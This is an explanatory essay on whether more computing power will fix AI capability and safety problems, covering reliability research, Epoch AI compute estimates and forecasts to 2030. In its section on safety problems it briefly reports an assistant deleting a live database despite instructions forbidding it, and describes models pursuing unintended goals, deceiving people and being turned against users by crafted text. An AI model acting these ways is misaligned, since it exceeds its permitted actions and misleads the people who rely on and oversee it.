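# Will more computing power solve AI's capability and safety problems, or create new ones?

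## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) train and run their models using very large amounts of computation, which people in the field call compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Some researchers expect that growth to fix most of the remaining problems with AI models. Others expect it to make the models more dangerous or to stop improving them, and some think compute gets credit for progress that came from better methods.

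METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures what models can do with a time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In December 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) had found that earlier models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The 80% figure is less reliable than it looks because both figures come from a single fitted curve, so a model's 80% horizon can drop when it improves on very long tasks, as one of that paper's main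 authors explains on METR's site. But a 50% success rate is too low for some jobs, which the same author notes are only worth automating at 98% or more.

Whether ten times the compute would make such a model reliable depends partly on what "half the time" means. The model could have a 50% chance of solving each task, or it could always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest. METR's data are closer to the second case. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a count in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

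Suppose extra compute allows ten attempts at each task instead of one. If every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of the ten succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. An all-or-nothing model, which always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, still scores 50% after ten attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for an average success rate *s*, the chance that *n* attempts include a correct one is at most 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ, and that it falls further below this limit as success rates differ more between tasks.

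Someone also has to pick the right attempt. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave a small model a set of mathematics problems. At least one of 100 samples was correct for 82.9% of the problems, rising to 98.44% with 10,000 samples. But the usual ways of choosing an answer without a checker, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after roughly 100 samples. According to Bay and Yearick, this is because a vote picks the model's most common answer, and when that answer is wrong, more samples only make the vote more certain to pick it. Repeated attempts can therefore improve reliability much more for code that comes with good tests than for legal advice.

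Using the tenfold increase to train a better model might work where retries fail, since the new model could always solve tasks that the old one never solved. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task of two tests. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period. Reliability, scored separately, rose moderately on a simulated customer-service desk and barely at all on a general-assistant test, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. These commercial models differ in data, training method and size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of compute.

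The reliable model would not necessarily be safer. In the customer-service test, which had 26 tasks and used another language model as judge, the most capable models broke the rules least often. But Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated and still pursue goals its user never wanted. Reliability helps people with bad intentions too. If an attack takes five steps in a row, a model that gets each step right half the time completes it in about 3% of tries, while one that is right 95% of the time completes it in about 77%.

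### Units of compute, and where it goes

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

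AI chip capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same peak performance. Installed compute is the total capacity of AI chips running in data centres at a given date, not the chips sold in a year or the compute used in one training run. It is far more than any one developer uses. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, which it puts at 10% to 15% of the world's supply.

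A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error or score to its size, data or compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For example, a developer who triples its chips and finds a training method that needs half the operations to reach the same performance has six times the effective compute.

Developers use compute on a model at three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows, the model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Each attempt requires running the model (inference), which is why the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis describes RL as heavy on inference. The third stage is inference with the trained model, and its compute includes any long reasoning before the model answers and any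 repeated attempts.

Companies spend more on the fourth use than on final training runs, though it gets less attention. Before committing to a large run, a company tests ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The error bars are wide and the sample is only three companies, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all three, despite their very different sizes.

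"Ten times the compute" is ambiguous. A company with ten times the chips may train a model ten times larger, serve more customers, or run more experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI thinks its development as a whole probably used more.

### Two sets of problems

Capability problems are failures to do what the user wants, such as being unreliable or making false statements. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which the most common worry about AI was inaccuracy and the work of checking for it.

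Models also do worse as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which the chance of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a human. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 50% becomes 25%. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, while Zhao shows that time-horizon curves alone are not enough to tell whether it does. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmarks suggest.

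Another problem is failure to learn on the job. An employee usually gets better at the work over six months, but a deployed model mostly stays the same until its developer retrains it. Palazzolo reports in *Why Some Researchers at OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Amazon Want to Change* that some researchers want new kinds of models to fix this, which implies that they don't expect scale alone to do it.

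Safety problems concern what a model does with its abilities. It may pursue goals that its developers did not intend, for instance because training rewarded a score that was a poor measure of the real aim. It may deceive people, which differs from making an honest error because the model has the correct information but gives a false picture anyway. Outsiders may manipulate it with text crafted to turn it against its user. A person who means harm may also misuse a model that is working properly.

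Some incidents could belong to either set. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the assistant lost track of the instruction, a more capable model should do better. If it understood the instruction but deleted the database anyway to serve some other goal, a more capable model might do the same thing more effectively. We can't tell from the outcome alone which happened, so we can't tell whether adding compute would help or make the problem worse.

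### Where the belief in scale came from

The belief has two much-cited sources. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge, in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. His claim was about which methods win, and people still had to find those methods, which in his account were search and learning. The essayist Gwern went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, after OpenAI's GPT-3, a model 117 times larger than its predecessor, proved able to learn new tasks from a few examples without any training aimed at that skill. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, simply training larger networks will produce more sophisticated behaviour. The weak version, which Gwern attributed to the laboratory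 DeepMind, holds that compute is necessary but that researchers must still invent the parts one by one. Gwern admitted to having long found the case for scale unconvincing, and could not say which abilities a larger model would gain. In a follow-up two years later, Gwern wrote that performance was still following the same curves as models grew.

### Four possible answers

The most hopeful answer is that more computing power solves both the capability and the safety problems. This is plausible insofar as safety failures are mistakes, such as a wrong refund or a forgotten instruction, because better models make fewer mistakes. The falling rate of rule-breaking in the customer-service test fits this view, though nobody in that test had a motive to misuse the model, and it included no check for hidden goals.

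More compute might instead solve the capability problems and make safety worse. People who hold this view think that training with more compute can make a model better at reaching goals without making the goals any better. The argument hardly needs that premise for misuse, because the harmful goal belongs to a person. The open question about misuse is whether safeguards improve as fast as the abilities they have to contain.

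A third view is that compute will stall before it solves either set of problems, because the supply runs short or because each further tenfold increase brings too little improvement. Marcus makes part of this case in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He objects that a 50% success threshold doesn't measure reliable performance, and he credits much of the recent gain to added tools such as code interpreters rather than to larger models. His first point is correct, but it shows only that reliability remains unproven, not that it has stopped improving.

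The last possibility is that compute matters less than algorithms and data. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the speed-up, and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders must take much of this on trust. The finding also covers only the change in pace, and compute, which was already growing before the speed-up, may account for much of the progress already under way. Progress in algorithms also depends on compute. As Epoch AI points out, testing whether a new method works at scale often takes a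 lot of it, and an AI model that helps with research runs on inference compute.

These answers can hold for different problems at once. More compute might stop models from making false statements, do little to help them learn on the job, and make misuse worse. Algorithms and data also changed while compute grew, so the improvement in models over those years doesn't show that compute caused it.

### Why the order of events matters

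More compute could also make AI less safe for a while and solve the problem later. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at one level of training compute, and a method that reliably controls it needs models trained on ten times as much. At the recent growth rate, the danger would precede the remedy by about 17 months. During that time, developers could only withhold the model, restrict who uses it or accept the risk. If the remedy came first, every developer would still have to adopt it, including those for whom it is costly. That would be difficult, but it would depend on rules and incentives rather than on making a discovery in time.

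Developers try to manage the order with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. A threshold helps only if the company notices in time that it has been crossed and has the safeguards ready. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared the November report with Anthropic's policy and thought the policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research already seemed to have been crossed. This was her reading, not a determination by Anthropic.

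A compute overhang is unused or newly available compute that would allow a sudden jump in capability once someone applies it. Gwern saw one in 2020, when several companies had the hardware and money to train models far larger than GPT-3 but had not tried. An overhang would make the timing worse because a sudden jump could produce the strong form of a dangerous ability first. With steady growth, testers can find a weak form and work on a remedy before the strong form arrives.

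## How much AI compute exists and how fast it has grown

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so every figure for the world's compute is an estimate. The main public source is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers the largest designers of AI chips, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

### How revenue becomes a chip count

Nvidia's chips make up about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia doesn't regularly say how many it sells, but it does report its revenue from AI computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. To estimate the number of chips sold, Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about its product mix, and divides each part by an estimated average price. For example, if Nvidia's revenue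 from a $25,000 chip was $25 billion, it sold a million of them. The main weakness of this method is the price estimate, which for the H100 in 2024 ranges from $25,000 to $32,000, partly because some customers buy bare chips and others buy whole servers.

Epoch AI uses different methods for other companies. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI works from Broadcom's statements about revenue and an estimate of what each chip costs to make. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a number the company disclosed, and for Huawei, on outside analysts.

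Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The revenue method gives fairly close estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell shortfall matters more than the Hopper excess because each Blackwell chip has about two and a half times the peak performance of an H100. If Huang's numbers are right, the method undercounted the total by roughly 0.9 million H100e.

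### From chips sold to compute in operation

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to H100 equivalents (H100e). It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) each chip can perform per second and divides it by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 chip counts as 2.3 H100e, and the H20, the weakened chip Nvidia made for China, counts as 0.15.

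By this measure, companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number of physical chips was also roughly 20 million, but only because powerful new chips happened to offset weaker ones.

Customers still had to install the chips. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e of compute was in operation at the end of 2025. If it takes two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, which supports the higher figure. But Nvidia may book a sale before the chips reach a data centre, for example when it sells to a company that builds servers, which supports the lower figure.

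The other uncertainties are smaller or partly cancel out. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for most chip models span a factor of about two, and it is least sure about Amazon's chips. It doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, which raises its total, and it leaves out sales before 2022, which lowers it. Both effects are small because more than 90% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was less than two years old.

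### Stock and flow

Installed compute is the total that exists at a given time, and each quarter's sales add to it. The two can grow at different rates and are easy to confuse. In the table below, the figures up to 2024 are sums of the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026, and those before 2024 cover only Nvidia and Google. The last row uses the later total of about 20 million.

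| Year | Sold during the year (million H100e) | Total sold by the end of the year (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 13 to 14 | about 20 |

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. In October its *Data Insights* gave a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Both rates describe sales, because the researchers fitted the January trend to quarterly sales even though the headline referred to total capacity. Most of the difference between the rates comes from their starting dates rather than from a slowdown during 2026. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and with the arrival of the H100, and only the trend that starts in 2022 includes that surge.

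The slower growth was already visible in the January data. Quarterly sales rose sixfold, from about 0.09 million H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 0.53 million a year later. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, they rose from 0.92 million to 3.9 million, or by a factor of 2.6 a year.

It's unclear whether growth has slowed further since then. Epoch AI sees some evidence that it has, but the result is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Meanwhile, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. The third-quarter shipments equal a tenth of everything the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

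The stock roughly tripled in 2025, while sales were 2.7 times those of 2024. The stock grew faster because sales in 2025 were large compared with the stock at the start of the year. As the stock builds up, its growth rate should fall towards that of sales. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, companies would add about 33 million H100e, and the stock would end the year at a little over 50 million, or 2.7 times where it began. This only extrapolates a trend, but it suggests that the 20 million figure is already far out of date.

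### Who uses the compute

OpenAI has disclosed more about its computing capacity than its rivals have. Its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to the equivalent of about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, a seventeenfold rise in two years.

For this conversion, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. A typical Blackwell server draws about 1,830 watts per chip, compared with 1,275 for an H100 server, but each Blackwell chip can perform about 2.5 times as many operations. A gigawatt of Blackwell chips therefore provides about 1.8 times as much compute as a gigawatt of H100s, which is why OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power capacity. A separate estimate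 based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the main figure.

Epoch AI's median estimates for the other leading developers at that date are 1.58 million H100e for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. With OpenAI, the five add up to about 6.1 million. That is 38% of the world's operating compute if the total was 16 million and 51% if it was 12 million. Epoch AI concluded in May that the five probably had less than half. The 51% figure is likely too high, because slower installation would also have reduced what Google and Meta had running.

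The estimates for individual companies vary in quality. Google has said that around half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, but it hasn't said how much of the rest goes to DeepMind, so the 90% range for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The Anthropic figure depends heavily on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI notes that the memo may be biased, so it allows for a larger error.

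Much of the remaining compute probably runs smaller developers' language models, open models that anyone can download, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Ownership is more concentrated than use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned around 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

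Only a tiny part of the total goes into the final training of released models. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, or about 0.9 million H100e based on its end-of-year capacity. If final training runs took 9.6% of that, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI's spending in 2024, the runs used the equivalent of fewer than 90,000 H100s. That would be about 0.5% of the compute operating worldwide. The number of chips in the world is therefore a poor guide to how much compute went into a particular model.

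### Why the growth rates differ

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | since 2020 |
| Agentic inference capacity | 4.6 times | one year, reported November 2026 |
| Compute used by OpenAI | about 4 times | 2023 to 2025 |
| Compute of the largest AI data centre | about 3.3 times | since August 2024 |
| Total compute sold | about 3 times | 2025 |
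| Compute sold each quarter | 2.5 times | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | since 2023 |

Somewhat more of the growth in supply comes from larger budgets than from better chips. The compute sold grows 2.5 times a year, but each dollar buys only 1.49 times as much performance as the year before, so spending on chips must be growing about 70% a year. This matches the growth in capital spending that Epoch AI reports for the largest cloud companies. Performance per dollar has improved unevenly. According to Epoch AI, it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

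Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips because developers use more chips in each run and run them for longer. They have had plenty of room to do this. The largest training run in a summary by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At their peak rate, 16 million H100e could do that much computation in about four and a half hours, although nobody could coordinate chips spread over so many sites and owners. The leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do indefinitely.

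The computing power of the largest single AI site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when a Google data centre held the record with 80,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. That is faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth Epoch AI found in the performance of leading AI supercomputers since 2019. The current record holder is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated 1.5 million H100e. Concentrating chips at one site makes larger training runs easier, but owners don't necessarily use them that way. Anthropic now rents all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's earlier site, and may use it mainly to serve customers.

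### Why peak performance is a poor measure of useful work

An H100-equivalent measures what a chip could do if it always performed arithmetic at full speed, but real chips often wait for data. To generate each new piece of text, a chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters and the stored conversation from memory, and large models also require many chips to pass data to each other. A chip with faster memory may therefore do more useful work than another with the same peak performance. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80, but Epoch AI counts each as one H100-equivalent.

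The amount of useful work chips can do also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates how many tokens (pieces of words) the world's AI chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run one open model, Kimi K2.6. The estimate ranges from 20 billion per second when the model has to take little text into account for each request to 500 million when it has to take in a very long text. This matters for AI agents, whose records of earlier steps can become very long.

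To deal with this, Epoch AI introduced an index in November 2026 that compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their peak arithmetic. By this index, capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. Newer systems have presumably improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic. If so, counts in H100e have recently understated how fast the capacity to run agents is growing. The 4.6 figure covers only one year, which is too short to establish a trend.

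### What is missing for the newest models

The estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year is well supported for the period up to early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the five largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and its 90% range for the annual growth rate is 4 to 6 times. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers a broader set of models and reports a similar rate, with compute for the most notable AI models growing 4.1 times a year since 2010.

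The evidence is much weaker after early 2025. Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models from after that point, and their developers have little reason to publish the numbers. Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute from its power capacity or cloud bill, but estimates for any single training run still span a wide range. Claims that a 2026 model improved because it had more training compute therefore rely mostly on a trend measured in older models.

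## Forecasts of compute to 2030 and what could slow it

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate much of their own research by the end of 2027. Its numbers on chips come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean based this projection on public information about the supply chain and kept it largely independent of the scenario's story, so it can be checked separately.

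### Dean's forecast

Dean expected a given area of AI chip to perform 1.35 times as much computation each year, and factories to produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Multiplying these rates gives annual growth of about 2.23 times, which he rounds to 2.25.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance for the same area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
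| Compute produced (million H100e) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at the end of the year (million H100e) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The 1.35 comes from a historical trend that Epoch AI measured. Dean compared it with Nvidia's Rubin chips, which he expected to have six times the H100's performance with about 2.4 times the chip area. That is a 2.5-fold gain for the same area over three years, which matches the trend. The scenario's story slightly affects the last column, because Dean assumed that AI companies would use AI to design specialised chips in 2027. This raised that year's performance figure from 2.2 to 2.4 and added about 5 million H100e.

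The 1.65 figure depends on what limits production. Factories print AI processors on discs of silicon called wafers. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, made by stacking memory chips, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor through dense connections. Dean expected wafers to be plentiful until 2027. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, had used at most 3% of its two most relevant production lines for them. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of those lines by 2027.

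That left memory and packaging as the limits. Suppliers of both had expanded capacity about 2.5 times in 2024 but planned to grow only about 1.6 times a year afterwards. Dean guessed that they would beat their plans and double capacity each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. The most important number in the forecast therefore depends on his judgement of how far suppliers would exceed their plans. After 2027 he expected wafers to run short and growth in chip production to fall to about 1.25 times a year.

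### What happened, and where the trend leads

Companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, close to Dean's forecast of 18 million, but partly because two of his errors offset each other. He put the total at the end of 2024 at 8.5 million, compared with 6.9 million in Epoch AI's count, and he expected 2025 to add 11 million when it added 13 to 14 million. The first error may be smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI's count leaves out some early sales. The second matters more for a forecast, because production grew faster than he thought it could.

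If sales keep growing at their measured rate of 2.5 times a year, the stock would grow as follows.

| Year | Added (million H100e) | Stock at the end of the year (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 20 + 33 = 53 |
| 2027 | 33 × 2.5 = 83 | 136 |
| 2028 | 83 × 2.5 = 206 | 342 |
| 2029 | 206 × 2.5 = 516 | 857 |
| 2030 | 516 × 2.5 = 1,290 | 2,150 |

On this path, Dean's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are both too low by about a quarter. But the table counts chips sold, and chips take time to install. Only about 33 to 42 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026, so Dean's forecast of 40 million would be about right.

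The later rows are much harder to believe, because they require spending on chips to keep rising by about 70% a year. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Four more years of such growth would bring it to about $8 trillion. The chips would also need a lot of electricity. Dean allows 550 watts per H100e in 2027, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, an H100e would need about 230 watts by 2030. Even if every chip in use were that efficient, 2,150 million H100e would draw about 490 gigawatts (GW). Growth will probably slow before then, and the forecasts disagree mainly about when.

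### When spending stops rising

Nesov (2025) argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that limited funding would slow the growth of compute. He compared the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips due at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The newer system is about 160 times as powerful, a growth rate of 3.55 times a year. Performance per dollar improves only about 1.4 times a year, and larger budgets account for the rest of the growth.

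A leading training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and Nesov estimated the cost of Abilene at $22 billion to $28 billion. If costs kept growing at that pace, the 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which he thought barely plausible. The 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more useful by then. Once budgets stop growing, the compute in a leading system can grow only as fast as the amount of compute a dollar buys. Nesov calculated that training systems would become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

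Dean replied in the comments that this was too pessimistic. He split the growth into yearly factors for chip efficiency (1.35), chip production (1.65) and the share of the world's chips that one training run uses (1.5), which multiply to roughly 3.4. He expected that in a slowdown the share would stop rising, but production would still grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year and efficiency by about 1.2, for a combined factor of roughly 1.55. He suspected that Nesov had overlooked chip companies' profit margins, which should shrink when demand weakens. Nesov answered that lower margins would help only once, saving less than three years out of more than twenty. He later accepted about 1.55 as plausible, assuming budgets would still grow by around 10% a year on average. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045.

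Both men therefore expect a large slowdown if AI does not pay off commercially, and their differences matter little before 2030. Both also assume that chips keep improving when spending stalls. That is doubtful, because chip sales pay for much of the research that improves chips.

Growth slows much more sharply in the largest training system than in the world's stock of chips, because owners keep their old chips when they buy new ones. If sales follow the trend until 2028 and spending then stays flat, each year's additions would be only 1.4 times the previous year's. Companies would add about 290 million H100e in 2029 and 400 million in 2030, bringing the stock to roughly 1 billion. That is half of what the trend gives, but still three times the 2028 stock.

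Current building plans are behind Nesov's path for 2028. His $140 billion system would have as much computing power as 15 million H100s. The largest site planned for that year in Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power* is Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, which should reach 2.26 GW in May 2028. At Dean's 550 watts per H100e, it would hold about 4 million H100e. A system of the size Nesov describes is still possible, because a company could link several such sites for one training run and some plans are probably not public.

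### How long developers can outgrow the world

The leading developers can increase their share of the world's chips only while others still have some. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together use 20% of the world's compute, roughly the position of OpenAI and Anthropic. If their compute grows fourfold each year while the world's grows threefold, their share after *t* years is 20% × (4/3)ᵗ. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the world total.

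The limit comes sooner if all the leading developers grow at that pace. Starting from 45% of the world's compute, about the middle of the range for the top five at the end of 2025, they would use all of it in less than three years. They won't get that far, because cloud customers and social media companies will also pay to keep their chips.

Dean's forecast relies on the same temporary source of growth. He expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4 times a year through 2027, with the world's supply growing 2.25 times a year and the company's share of it growing 1.5 times. He expected that company to use 10 GW in December 2027, which is close to OpenAI's plans. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on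 compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026.

Once the developers' share stops rising, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, according to Epoch AI. It thinks the industry could do this from a base of about $1 trillion in 2027 only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

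A company whose total compute grows slowly can still enlarge its biggest training run for a while, by taking chips from experiments or customers or by training for longer. Longer runs have already contributed a lot to the growth in training compute. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports Epoch AI's breakdown of that growth since 2018, in which the number of chips grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, the length of runs by 1.5 and the speed of chips by 1.4. But if a three-month run became 1.5 times longer every year, after six years it would take almost three years, and the model would be out of date before it was finished.

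### Memory, packaging and lithography

Dean's two near-term limits still hold in 2026, though analysts disagree about which is tighter. Enverus, an energy data company, names advanced packaging as the main near-term bottleneck. In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, predicted an enormous memory crunch. He also predicted that by 2030 the main constraint would be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on wafers. Factories cannot make the most advanced chips without these machines.

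Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, builds on work by Patel and assumes there will be about 700 EUV machines by 2031. These could produce 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards if used only for AI, or 390 to 430 GW if half their capacity went to AI. Europe 2031 calls the half-capacity estimate a conservative upper bound and forecasts a world total of about 370 GW in 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026.

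AI may get less than half of the world's EUV capacity. According to Enverus, it used 20% to 25% in 2025 and will use only about 30% by 2030. At 30%, the same machines would produce roughly 235 to 260 GW, and the world total would fall well short of 370 GW. AI companies could outbid phone and laptop makers for more of the capacity, but the forecast depends on their doing so. ASML also plans to raise its production capacity for most EUV machines by about 30% in 2027, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter. AI chip sales are growing far faster than that, so AI's share of the machines has to rise for sales to stay on trend.

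Enverus's forecast is much lower than Europe 2031's. Enverus expects factories to produce 25 GW of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. Even if they produced 25 GW every year from 2026 to 2030, they would add only 125 GW. Definitions may explain some of the gap, since a data centre draws more power than its chips alone, but probably not all of it.

### Electricity

Experts disagree more about electricity than about chips. Patel said in March 2026 that power in the United States would not be a problem. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) instead sees the power grid as the real bottleneck, with electricity supply barely keeping up with new data centres. The article also counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW.

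The IEA expects the electricity used by all data centres to double by 2030. Its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that use by AI-focused data centres will triple over the same period. The agency thinks bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely, but growth could be faster after 2030 as companies invest in removing them.

The IEA's estimate that electricity use will triple by 2030 is hard to reconcile with the trend in chip sales. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.34 each year, three times the electricity would support about 13 times the compute, or 260 million H100e. On their present trend, chip sales would pass that in 2028. Either sales growth will slow very soon, many of the chips will sit idle, or the IEA's estimate is too low. Sales in 2025 and 2026 show no sign of such a slowdown, so the estimate is probably too low unless delays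 in grid connections start to idle a large share of the chips already sold.

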